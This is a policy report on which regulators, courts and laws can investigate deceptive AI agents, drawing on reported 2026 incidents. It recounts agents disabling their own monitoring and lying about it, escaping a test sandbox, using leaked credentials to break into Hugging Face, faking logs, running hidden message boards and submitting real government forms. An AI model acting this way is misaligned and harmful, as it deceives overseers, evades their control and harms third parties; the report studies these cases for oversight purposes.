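# Who Can Investigate Deceptive Behavior in Deployed AI Systems

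## What counts as deception and what an investigator needs

An AI system behaves deceptively when its conduct tends to give someone a false belief, whether or not anyone can show that the system intends to. A chatbot that invents a refund policy behaves deceptively in this sense. So does a coding program that deletes a safety check and then reports that the check is still in place.

Governments have had to take deceptive AI behavior seriously because companies now rely on AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks such as writing software or searching the web with little human supervision. During 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, disclosed a series of incidents in which its agents broke into other organizations' computers or weakened the tools that monitored the agents. Authorities in the United States and Australia responded with inquiries. Most of the bodies that can investigate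 such incidents, including consumer protection agencies, sector regulators, courts and legislatures, existed long before AI agents. Which of them can act depends on who misled whom and whether the system was in real use at the time.

### Who misleads whom

In the most familiar kind of deception, a company makes a false claim about its AI product and the public believes it. The AI itself need not misbehave. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, accused DoNotPay of advertising a "robot lawyer" without testing whether its output matched a human lawyer's, and the company settled.

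A model can also mislead its own user. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending machine in the company's office. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) recounts how Claude proposed to deliver products "in person", wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When someone pointed out that it was a computer program, it tried to contact Anthropic's security team.

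A model may mislead the developer or operator that runs it, which is a problem because developers rely on a model's own reports to find out what it has done. OpenAI described two such incidents on October 20, 2026. On October 3, an agent built on GPT-6.1 Sol was repairing a testing system. It treated an earlier instruction not to send messages while searching the company's Slack chat history as a reason to switch off automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team. In the other incident, which OpenAI discovered on October 6, an agent running on GPT-6 Astra was migrating a program. It removed the program's monitoring component to make the code match a reference version, then told the programmer that it had not done so. Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards and had read routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents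 disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

Only the Astra agent made a false statement. The other agent's conduct still fits the definition, since a security team that receives no alerts will tend to believe nothing is wrong. OpenAI had also seen several agents launch software with monitoring switched off, as The Korea Times reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). Deccan Chronicle noted in *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) that the company did not class the two incidents among its most severe, but it had no "satisfying explanation" for them.

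These events may also bear on OpenAI's public statements. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI listed "universal monitoring" among the protections on its internal work with the model. No authority has publicly found that claim misleading, but an investigator would want to know whether it refers to the layer of monitoring the agent removed or to a different one.

Finally, an agent can mislead a third party that has no relationship with its developer, for instance by using credentials it has no right to. The main example is the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well several models could break into software, and had reduced the models' usual safeguards for the test. The agents were supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026)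 reports that agents running mainly on an unreleased research model got out to the internet by July 8, and that on July 10 one of them found 14 Hugging Face user credentials exposed online and shared them with other agents. Anyone at Hugging Face who saw those accounts active had reason to think that their owners were using them. The agents then exploited further flaws and ran their own commands on dozens of Hugging Face servers.

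The agents were looking for the answers to the test. According to Novaknown's *Alabama Put OpenAI's Agent Escape Under Subpoena* (2026), Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13 and found that the customer material the agents reached consisted of five datasets linked to evaluations and some search-query metadata. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated July 16, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system but did not identify whose it was. OpenAI's security staff noticed unusual activity on July 19 and connected it to Hugging Face the next day, and OpenAI announced its involvement on July 21.

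The June breach of an Australian government website resembles the Hugging Face intrusion but is harder to call deception. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. Early on June 19, Australian time, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, which administers Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The agent found a way to make the server run instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, got a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal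 information.

"Unauthorized access" describes this breach better than "deception" does, because nothing in that account has the agent posing as somebody else. The breach is still relevant because the obstacles to investigating it are much the same as for deception. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach internally by August 12. It emailed Services Australia on September 10, about twelve weeks after the breach, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese spoke about it publicly on September 24.

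### Deployed, in internal use or under test

A deployed system is one in real use, by customers or inside the company that built it, and not only in a test. The Hugging Face agents were being tested, so they were not deployed. The same is true of the Medicare agent if OpenAI's description of an internal evaluation is right. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) attributes that description to the company. The agents in the two monitoring incidents were deployed, because they were doing real coding work inside OpenAI, though not for its customers.

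In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate, or ASD (2026), the government's cyber security agency, publicized the case of a consumer's AI assistant that had removed another customer from a gym's waiting list while booking a class for its user. The assistant was a deployed system, but its conduct looks more like overreach than deception.

Jurisdiction often depends on these distinctions. The EU's AI Act, for example, covers companies that place AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, and systems whose output people use in the EU. A research prototype that its developer never planned to release is hard to describe as being on a market. Consumer laws raise a similar difficulty, since they generally assume that something is being offered to consumers.

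Still, an investigator should give limited weight to a company's claim that an incident was a test. Hugging Face and Services Australia were running live services, and an agent does the same damage to them whether a researcher or a paying customer started it. The developer is also usually the one who calls it a test, and outsiders struggle to check that. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, includes 24 incidents drawn from public documents, and METR says only that it believes most of them occurred in real use. An investigator should therefore ask for records that show what the system was doing and for whom.

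### Error, intention and the likelihood of being misled

The vending machine trial included both error and deception. Claude repeatedly sold novelty metal cubes at a loss, which was bad business but gave nobody a false belief. It also offered to deliver goods in person, which was a false statement to people who might have acted on it.

Researchers who study deception in models often use the term more narrowly, for cases where the system had the correct information and stated the opposite. The Astra agent's denial looks like such a case, since the agent had removed the monitor, whereas Claude's blazer claim looks more like confusion. Telling the two apart takes technical work on the model and its logs. The distinction matters much more to anyone trying to fix the model than it does under consumer law.

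Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances and is material, which means likely to affect what they choose to do. EU law uses a similar test built around the average consumer. Neither test requires proof that anyone meant to deceive. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice held that UPC, a Hungarian cable company, had engaged in a misleading commercial practice when it gave a customer the wrong date for the period he had paid for, even though this was a mistake and affected only one person. An honest error by a customer service chatbot could fall under the same rule. Claude's claim, while running a vending business, that it would turn up in a blazer and red tie would make a weak case, because few adults would believe it.

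Lawmakers had good reasons for this approach well before AI. A misled customer loses the same money whether the seller lied or blundered, and lies are hard to prove. They are even harder to prove with AI agents, because people can read the same conduct in opposite ways. OpenAI maintained that its models acted without malicious intent in the Hugging Face intrusion and were only trying to solve the test. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write that company's technical review, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Yet OpenAI also published reasoning traces, the text that a model writes while working towards an answer. In one of them, an agent observes that it is attacking a third party with a leaked credential, calls this "arguably unauthorized", and then goes back to looking for the solution.

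If liability depended on what the machine intended, a court would have to choose between those readings, and there is no agreed method for doing so. The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, whose work Gardhouse and colleagues cite, treat AI systems as risky agents without intentions and argue that the law should judge their conduct by objective standards.

Intent still matters in fraud and in much of computer crime. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking statute, applies to people who intentionally or knowingly access a computer without authorization. OpenAI says no human directed its agents to attack Hugging Face. If that is true, a prosecutor would have difficulty finding a defendant with the required state of mind. A consumer protection agency doesn't have to prove intent, but its case must involve a consumer. The programmer whom the Astra agent misled was working inside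 OpenAI, not buying anything. Consumer law offers little help with that kind of deception, so an investigator will probably have to turn to statutes written specifically for AI.

### Standing and the four needs

In this report, a public body has standing if it is legally entitled to open an inquiry. In court, standing has a narrower meaning, which is a particular plaintiff's right to sue. To have standing in a US federal court, a plaintiff must show a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that the court can remedy.

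Alabama's attorney general responded to the Hugging Face intrusion by opening an investigation of OpenAI on August 24 under the state's deceptive trade practices law. Novaknown points out that the attorney general did not identify any Alabama resident who had been harmed. A private citizen who could not show an injury could not have brought a federal lawsuit on the same facts. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that California has since issued a subpoena and that the FTC was reportedly widening an inquiry into several developers.

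Opening an inquiry is the easy part. To finish one, an investigator needs authority, compulsion, access and capacity.

An investigator needs authority, compulsion, access and capacity. Authority is a law that covers the conduct and gives a public body standing to investigate it. Compulsion is the power to force disclosure. When OpenAI wrote to Services Australia about the Medicare breach, it offered a briefing and "supporting evidence", but a company that volunteers evidence also decides what to leave out. Access means being able to examine the logs of what an agent did, its reasoning traces, and a saved copy of the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). A company can answer a subpoena with policies and emails and still provide none of these. Capacity is the skill to interpret this technical record.

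OpenAI's handling of the weeks before the intrusion shows that an institution can have authority, compulsion and access and still fail. The company controlled the systems, owned the logs and could require any employee to answer questions. In late May an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages through a shared software server and also saw instances of forbidden internet access. In early July heavy agent activity knocked that server out, and on July 5 OpenAI opened a security incident. Staff blocked one known route to higher privileges, removed exposed credentials and later rebuilt the server, which incidentally erased the agents' message board. But the people leading the response did not know that the board existed or understand what the communication between agents meant. The company resumed its tests, and by July 8 the agents had a new board and a new way onto the internet. Axios'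 *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists this among several failures to notice or act on the signs.

OpenAI had plenty of skilled people, and its difficulty was partly that the information didn't reach the right ones. But an outside agency would start with fewer engineers and no prior knowledge of the systems. After the intrusion, OpenAI worked with the security firm CrowdStrike to validate its understanding of events, while METR and another research group, Redwood Research, separately examined the models' behavior. A state attorney general's office that receives the same logs should expect to need at least as much help.

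## Learning that an incident happened

An agency cannot investigate an incident it has not heard about. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require developers of the most powerful models to report certain incidents, but little of what the public knows about the 2026 break-ins by AI agents came through those laws. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, the news came from independent researchers, government evaluators, AI firms that disclosed voluntarily, and the companies their agents had breached.

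### Who must report, and how fast

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2025; fines possible from August 2, 2026 |
| Who reports | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Large frontier developers | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| To whom | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office |
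| What | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Serious incident |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; under the Code of Practice, 2, 5, 10 or 15 days depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

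The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, counts later fine-tuning towards the 10^26-operation threshold for a "frontier model". Developers seldom publish a model's total, so an investigator may first have to establish that the law covers the model. SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report, but it penalizes only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue for failing to do so.

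A California report needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain statement of what happened and whether the company was using the model internally. The developer need not attach logs or reasoning traces. Members of the public can also file reports, but the Office of Emergency Services has to review only those from developers. Large developers must also send the office a summary of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries could alert the state to a problem before it becomes an incident.

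New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. The text from the New York State Senate repeals and replaces the original article, so descriptions from 2025 are unreliable. The legal summary *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains that the new version uses some of California's key definitions but shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. Reports to New York will contain the same four items as reports to California, according to IRMI, an insurance publisher. But New York's new office will also be able to make rules requiring follow-up reports, PolicyRisk notes in its summary of the bill. Illinois also has a frontier AI law, SB 315, which *Congress moves at tech pace* lists among the state laws that a pending federal bill would displace.

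Three days is not long enough to work out what an agent did. Hugging Face, for example, had to reconstruct thousands of actions. Still, early notice gives an authority the chance to demand that the company keep its logs and a copy of the model, and the company can correct an incomplete first report later. California expressly allows amended reports, so its longer deadline improves accuracy less than it would if the first report were final.

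The EU's reporting deadlines in days come from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that OpenAI and most other large developers signed in 2025 to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. They have fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights. Each deadline runs from the day the company learns that its model was involved. The company must then send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Companies that did not sign, such as Meta, which declined in 2025, have only the vaguer standard in the Act.

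### Would the disabled monitoring count in California?

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require death, bodily injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The fourth covers a model that uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to "subvert the controls or monitoring" the developer has in place. This sounds like what OpenAI's agents did in October, but the category leaves out deception that a test was set up to provoke, and it applies only if the model's conduct shows that the risk of a catastrophe has materially increased.

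The GPT-6 Astra agent was doing real coding work, so the evaluation exception does not apply, and it was plainly being deceptive when it denied removing the monitoring component. The lie helped keep the monitoring off, because a programmer who believed it had no reason to put the component back. OpenAI would therefore have only a weak argument that the agent did not deceive anyone *in order to* subvert monitoring, even though the agent removed the component to match a reference version and lied only afterwards.

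The GPT-6.1 Sol agent, which switched off alerts to the security team, is harder to classify as deceptive. It made no false statement, and switching off alerts is not obviously deceptive in itself.

Both cases probably fail the catastrophic risk requirement, because removing the monitor from one program falls far short of SB 53's definition. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading the control of its developer or user.

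The best argument for reporting is that the list includes evading control, and a model that removes a monitor and lies about it has shown that it can take a step toward doing so. But the law gives no baseline for judging whether a risk has "materially increased". The developer makes that judgment first, and OpenAI did not class these incidents among its most severe.

If the Astra incident qualified, OpenAI had until October 21 to report it, fifteen days after discovering it. OpenAI told the public on October 20. Nobody can use a records request to find out whether it also told the state, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law. CalMatters (2025) reported that legislators and the governor may receive the reports, possibly with trade secrets removed. The state's first anonymized summary of the reports is due in 2027.

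The attorney general can also investigate without an incident report. SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The attorney general could ask whether OpenAI's claim of "universal monitoring" for its internal work with Astra violated this rule.

At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services told lawmakers that the Hugging Face intrusion "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Most of the definition doesn't apply because the intrusion caused no deaths or billion-dollar losses. The evaluation exception is a weaker reason to exclude the intrusion than it looks, because METR found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, and OpenAI's test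 was designed to elicit hacking, not false logs. Whether the intrusion meets the definition therefore probably depends on the catastrophic-risk clause here too.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the intrusion. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that even OpenAI now wants a stronger law.

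### Why OpenAI reported one incident to the EU and not another

Under Article 3(49) of the EU's AI Act, an incident is serious if it "directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition does not mention deception. It does not cover a failed attempt or a model's lie to its developer that has no further consequences, so the October monitoring incidents would almost certainly not qualify.

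OpenAI has filed at least one report with the AI Office, but accounts differ on which incident it concerned. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) took the report to be about a dormant German-language wiki that OpenAI's agents had used as a message board. Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (September 18) reported that the company notified the EU about Hugging Face and not about the wiki. Euractiv is more likely right, since GovAI also describes a notification about Hugging Face and cites the Commission's recording.

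Hennis's legal point still holds after the correction. On a narrow reading of Article 3(49), OpenAI did not have to file a report, because nobody died at Hugging Face and critical infrastructure kept running. The agents were also running mainly on an unreleased model, which gave OpenAI another argument against filing.

The definition can also be read broadly, because it includes the word "indirectly" and because a break-in that exposed personal data could breach obligations that protect fundamental rights. The Code of Practice goes further and sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, which Article 3(49) does not mention. OpenAI connected its agents to Hugging Face on July 20, so under the Code it would have had until July 25 to report. Hennis notes that the Commission has not disclosed when it received the report or which provision the report came under.

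The facts are also in dispute in the case of RubyGems, an online registry from which programmers download software packages. In September independent security researchers reported that OpenAI agents had targeted the registry in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit flaws. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in touch with OpenAI, but had received no formal report.

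OpenAI could defend its decision not to file even if the researchers are right that the agents attempted an attack, because an attempt that causes no serious harm falls outside Article 3(49). If OpenAI's own account is right, there was nothing to report. The law is meant to bring records of such incidents to a regulator's attention, but most of the records that would settle what happened here could stay with OpenAI.

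A developer has some reason to file a report when in doubt. Signatories to the Code recognise that reporting "is not an admission of wrongdoing", and failing to report can lead to a large fine. But filing also invites questions. The Commission is now examining OpenAI's report, for example. Euractiv's reporting suggests that OpenAI interprets the duty to report fairly narrowly.

The Code partly covers near misses, meaning events that could have caused harm but did not. Signatories must consider them when identifying risks. If near misses cast doubt on earlier conclusions, signatories must also reassess their safety framework and update the model report they send to the AI Office. The AI Office might therefore learn about something like the monitoring incidents from an updated model report, probably well after the event. GovAI recommends requiring developers to report near misses directly,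 along with incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. This would catch more deception than any change to the deadlines, because a model that deceives its developer will often do so long before it hurts anyone.

### The federal mandate of October 2026

The United States has no general federal duty to report AI incidents, although the White House has announced one. The announcement followed a disclosure by Anthropic. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, recounts that one of the company's test models was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete applications. An Anthropic model also sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide.

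On October 9 the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, President Trump's new AI task force, responded that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair the damage. They called this "not optional". Their statement, which Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) published in full in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, cites no statute and sets no deadline or penalty. The closest thing to a legal basis it mentions is a memorandum of understanding with the leading AI companies.

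That memorandum is apparently the accord that AI executives signed in September. Trump has called it "morally binding", which does not imply that a court would enforce it. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force discussed no new laws or rules when it adopted its charter on October 15. Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, is to design the reporting system.

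A White House task force would need an act of Congress, a rule made under one, or a contract to impose a legal duty on private companies. The closest existing statute is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, which will give operators of critical infrastructure 72 hours to report major cyber incidents. Mascellino (2026) reported in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* that the rule needed to put the act into effect was still waiting for White House review in November. Even once the rule takes effect, the duty to report would normally fall on the organization whose systems an agent broke into, not on the agent's developer.

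So the October mandate is best understood as political pressure, though it comes from people with powers of their own. The FTC chair helps lead the task force. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that, five days after the statement, the FTC demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic under its existing consumer protection authority.

The most useful product of this federal effort may be the definition of a "control incident" in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), in which NIST, NSA and CISA set out ten voluntary practices, including notifying the government. The term covers significant actions that nobody instructed an agent to take and that compromise the limits or oversight its operator has imposed. The definition doesn't require a minimum number of deaths or financial loss. Both October monitoring incidents and the Hugging Face intrusion would probably qualify.

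These practices could become legally binding in California. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services designate a federal guidance document as an alternative to the state's reporting rules if its standards are at least as strict. A developer that opted in would then break state law if it failed to meet the federal standards. Federal policy may be moving from threats to incentives. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* reports that in November the task force advised agencies to limit liability for companies that report incidents. It is a software company's blog post, so it is not the strongest source.

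### Employees who come forward

When a company decides that an incident is not reportable, an employee may be the only person able to tell the authorities. SB 53 protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for going to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. To be protected, they must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from catastrophic risk.

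Covered employees have strong protection. An employee who sues needs to show only that the disclosure probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

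But few people qualify for SB 53's whistleblower protections. The programmer whom the Astra agent misled was migrating software, which is probably not a risk management job. A member of the security team that stopped receiving alerts is more likely to qualify. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments narrowed eligibility. The definition mentions only employees, which appears to leave out contractors. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that outside companies that evaluate models have no protection from retaliation, although they may be the first to notice deception.

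Other employees can rely on California's general whistleblower statute, which SB 53 leaves intact. It protects people who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of law. That would help the programmer if OpenAI had unlawfully failed to report the Astra incident, but not if the incident was merely alarming. Whether any of these rules would help the three safety employees OpenAI dismissed depends on their duties and what they disclosed.

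CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found no whistleblower protection in the RAISE Act, so workers in New York would rely on the state's general labor law. The EU's AI Act extends the bloc's whistleblower directive to people who report violations of the Act, and the directive covers contractors and former staff as well as employees. The AI Office has an anonymous reporting channel that an engineer in San Francisco can use, but European law may not protect that engineer from retaliation by an American employer.

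### What public databases can add

Anyone can search a public incident database, with or without legal powers. The nonprofit Partnership on AI established the best known one, the AI Incident Database, which contains more than 2,000 reports of harm. Investigators can use it mainly to find similar cases. For example, ten earlier reports of a chatbot inventing refund policies would help show that its operator had reason to know of the problem, and they might lead to witnesses.

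Incident databases are much weaker on deception inside AI companies. They depend heavily on press coverage and concentrate on tangible harm from deployed systems, so they mostly omit near misses and internal incidents. Successful deception may also go unreported because nobody notices it. Comparing totals across databases is risky because their compilers count different things. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which counts near misses as incidents, reports that there was no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025.

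An entry may not identify the developer. When Hugging Face disclosed its break-in, it did not say whose agent was responsible, and OpenAI came forward only five days later. For this reason, GovAI wants developers to make their agents easier to trace. Until they do, an authority may learn from a victim's report what damage was done but not which company to question.

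## Opening a federal consumer protection case in the United States

Once someone can name the company behind an incident, the Federal Trade Commission is often the first federal agency able to act. It can do so without an incident report or an AI statute. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in most of the economy. Unfairness and deception have separate tests, and the FTC has to prove only one.

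### The tests for deception and unfairness

A deception case requires a representation, omission or practice that is material and likely to mislead reasonable consumers. The FTC doesn't have to show that any particular consumer was misled, as the advocacy group Free Press (2026) noted in comments to the agency. The FTC presumes that a company's express claims are material, though the company can try to prove otherwise.

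A company must have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. This requirement, called substantiation, suits AI cases well because the FTC can ask for the tests behind an advertisement. If the company never ran any, the FTC has a case without having to work out how well the model performs.

A practice can be unfair even if it involves no false statement. Under a definition Congress added in 1994, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Injury usually means lost money or harm to health or safety, and small losses to many people can add up to a substantial injury.

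### False claims by the company

Most of the AI deception cases the FTC has completed concern companies' claims about their products. DoNotPay, the seller of the "robot lawyer", agreed to pay $193,000 and notify past subscribers. Its final order, from January 2025, also bars it from claiming without evidence that the service performs like a human lawyer. Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate, but the FTC alleged that testing showed 53% accuracy on general text. Workado paid nothing, but it had to notify its customers and must now have evidence for such claims.

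A more recent case involved Cox Media Group and two other firms, which sold an AI-powered marketing service called "Active Listening". The FTC (2026) alleged that they had deceived customers about what the service was, and in August it finalized orders requiring the three firms to pay $930,000 in total.

All three cases ended in settlements. In a typical FTC settlement, the company admits no wrongdoing, no judge rules on the facts, and the FTC publishes its allegations and the company's obligations. The settlement order matters most if the company violates it, because each violation can then bring a civil penalty of more than $50,000.

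The FTC could examine OpenAI's claim of "universal monitoring" in the same way, by asking what evidence the company had when it made the claim. Materiality would be harder to prove, because OpenAI could argue that few people choose a chatbot based on how its maker supervises internal coding work. Businesses that run the same model as an agent may care more, and the FTC has long treated business customers, such as those that buy marketing services, as consumers.

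### When the model makes the false statement

It is less clear whether a company is responsible under Section 5 for a false statement that its model generates. No US appeals court appears to have decided the question.

In the best known ruling, a Canadian case from 2024, a passenger won about C$800 from Air Canada after the airline's chatbot wrongly told him that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A British Columbia tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for all the information on its website. The ruling does not bind US courts, but its reasoning fits Section 5 well. US courts have long held companies liable for false statements by their sales staff, even when management never authorized them.

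The FTC also seems to think that a chatbot's words can be the company's, judging by how it worded a recent request for information. *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) required makers of companion chatbots to describe the representations they had "disseminated or caused to be disseminated", including statements made through the chatbots. The subjects included the abilities of characters presented as licensed professionals. The request was part of a study and has no force as precedent.

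A policy statement that the FTC (2026) proposed in July points to a narrower theory, under which an AI company may be deceiving consumers if it distorts its system's outputs to serve undisclosed ideological aims. The representation at issue is the company's own promise of accuracy. Frankfurt Kurnit, a law firm, notes in *FTC seeks comment on AI accuracy policy statement* (2026) that the agency quoted AI companies' marketing as evidence of that promise. A false answer helps show that the promise was misleading, but it isn't itself the violation.

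The proposal also largely excuses honest errors. Wrong answers caused by real technical limits would not violate Section 5 on their own, according to the law firm Spencer Fane (2026), although a company could still deceive people by overstating its system's accuracy. The FTC objects to intentional steering, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026).

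That distinction leaves out an important kind of deception. Suppose a coding agent has learned during training to report that it ran a customer's tests when it did not. "Steering" doesn't fit well because nobody designed the agent to lie, and "technical limit" doesn't fit well because the agent had the correct information. The FTC's best argument would probably be that the company deceived customers by omission, since it knew from its own testing that the agent misreported its work and sold it without a warning. An investigator should therefore find out what the company's tests showed and when its managers saw the results.

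The main objection to going further rests on free speech law. In *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026), three digital rights groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, argued that the FTC may police AI companies' marketing and security claims but not the substance of their systems' output. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) notes that the FTC refused in 2004 to challenge Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced" because doing so would have required judging the network's news coverage.

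This objection is strong against federal supervision of how chatbots discuss politics, but much weaker when a shop's chatbot misstates the refund policy, since the First Amendment does not protect false commercial speech. The three groups themselves accept that the FTC can pursue "specific false statements tied to concrete commercial injuries".

So the FTC's case is strongest when a chatbot misdescribes its operator's own goods, prices or terms. It is fairly strong when a product misreports work it has done for a paying customer, and weak when a general assistant gets a fact about the world wrong. On this view, Anthropic would be responsible for Claude's blazer claim, but the deception case would be weak, and an unfairness case would be no stronger because nobody suffered a real injury.

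### When the model misleads its developer or a third party

The programmer whom the GPT-6 Astra agent misled was not a consumer, so the FTC would need to base a case on either a misleading public claim, such as the one about universal monitoring, or an unfairness theory that connects the agent's conduct to an injury outside the company.

The FTC has made such a connection before. In 2023 it accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of unfairly using a facial recognition system that wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters. Staff who believed the alerts followed people around the store, searched them or called the police, so errors that misled the company harmed its customers. Rite Aid settled and accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance.

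Nothing comparable has come to light about the Astra incident. The FTC would have to argue that losing a monitoring component without knowing it was *likely* to injure consumers. Courts may not accept a remote risk. In a 2016 ruling on the data security of the medical laboratory LabMD, a federal appeals court doubted that "likely" could cover a low-probability harm. The FTC would have a much stronger case with evidence that the same model misreports its work to paying customers.

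The Hugging Face intrusion is also a poor deception case, because any false impression the agents gave was unrelated to anyone's decision to buy something.

An unfairness claim fits better. It would not fail simply because Hugging Face's users were not OpenAI's customers. In 2010 the federal appeals court that covers California upheld an unfairness ruling against Neovi, even though the victims had never dealt with the company. Neovi's website had let fraudsters create checks drawn on other people's bank accounts. Hugging Face's users could not have avoided the intrusion. OpenAI might point to the benefits of testing how well its models can hack, but a properly isolated test would have provided the same benefits.

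Substantial injury is the difficult element to prove, because the agents are known to have reached very little customer material. Hugging Face bore the cost of investigating and repairing its systems, but it is doubtful that this makes it an injured consumer. An investigator who wants to bring an unfairness claim should look for losses among the people whose credentials the agents used.

### From a first request to a court order

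The FTC can begin with a study, using orders issued under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act. It can also begin with a law enforcement investigation, using civil investigative demands, which work like subpoenas.

| | 6(b) order | Civil investigative demand |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Study an industry without alleging a violation | Gather evidence for a possible case |
| What the FTC can require | Written answers and documents | Documents, data, written answers and oral testimony |
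| Typical recipients | Five to ten companies | Anyone likely to hold relevant evidence |
| Usual outcome | A staff report | A lawsuit, a settlement or a decision to close the matter |

Federal Trade Commission staff can use compulsory process only after the commissioners authorize it. The National Law Review reported that the commissioners did this for AI products in late 2023, when they unanimously approved a resolution letting staff use civil investigative demands to investigate products that use AI or claim to. A commissioner must still sign each demand, but the commissioners don't need to vote again.

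A demand can also require a witness to attend an investigational hearing, a private session where FTC staff question the witness under oath. The witness's lawyer attends, and a reporter takes a transcript. The hearing is the best opportunity to ask an engineer what a log entry means or to ask an executive to identify who approved a safety claim.

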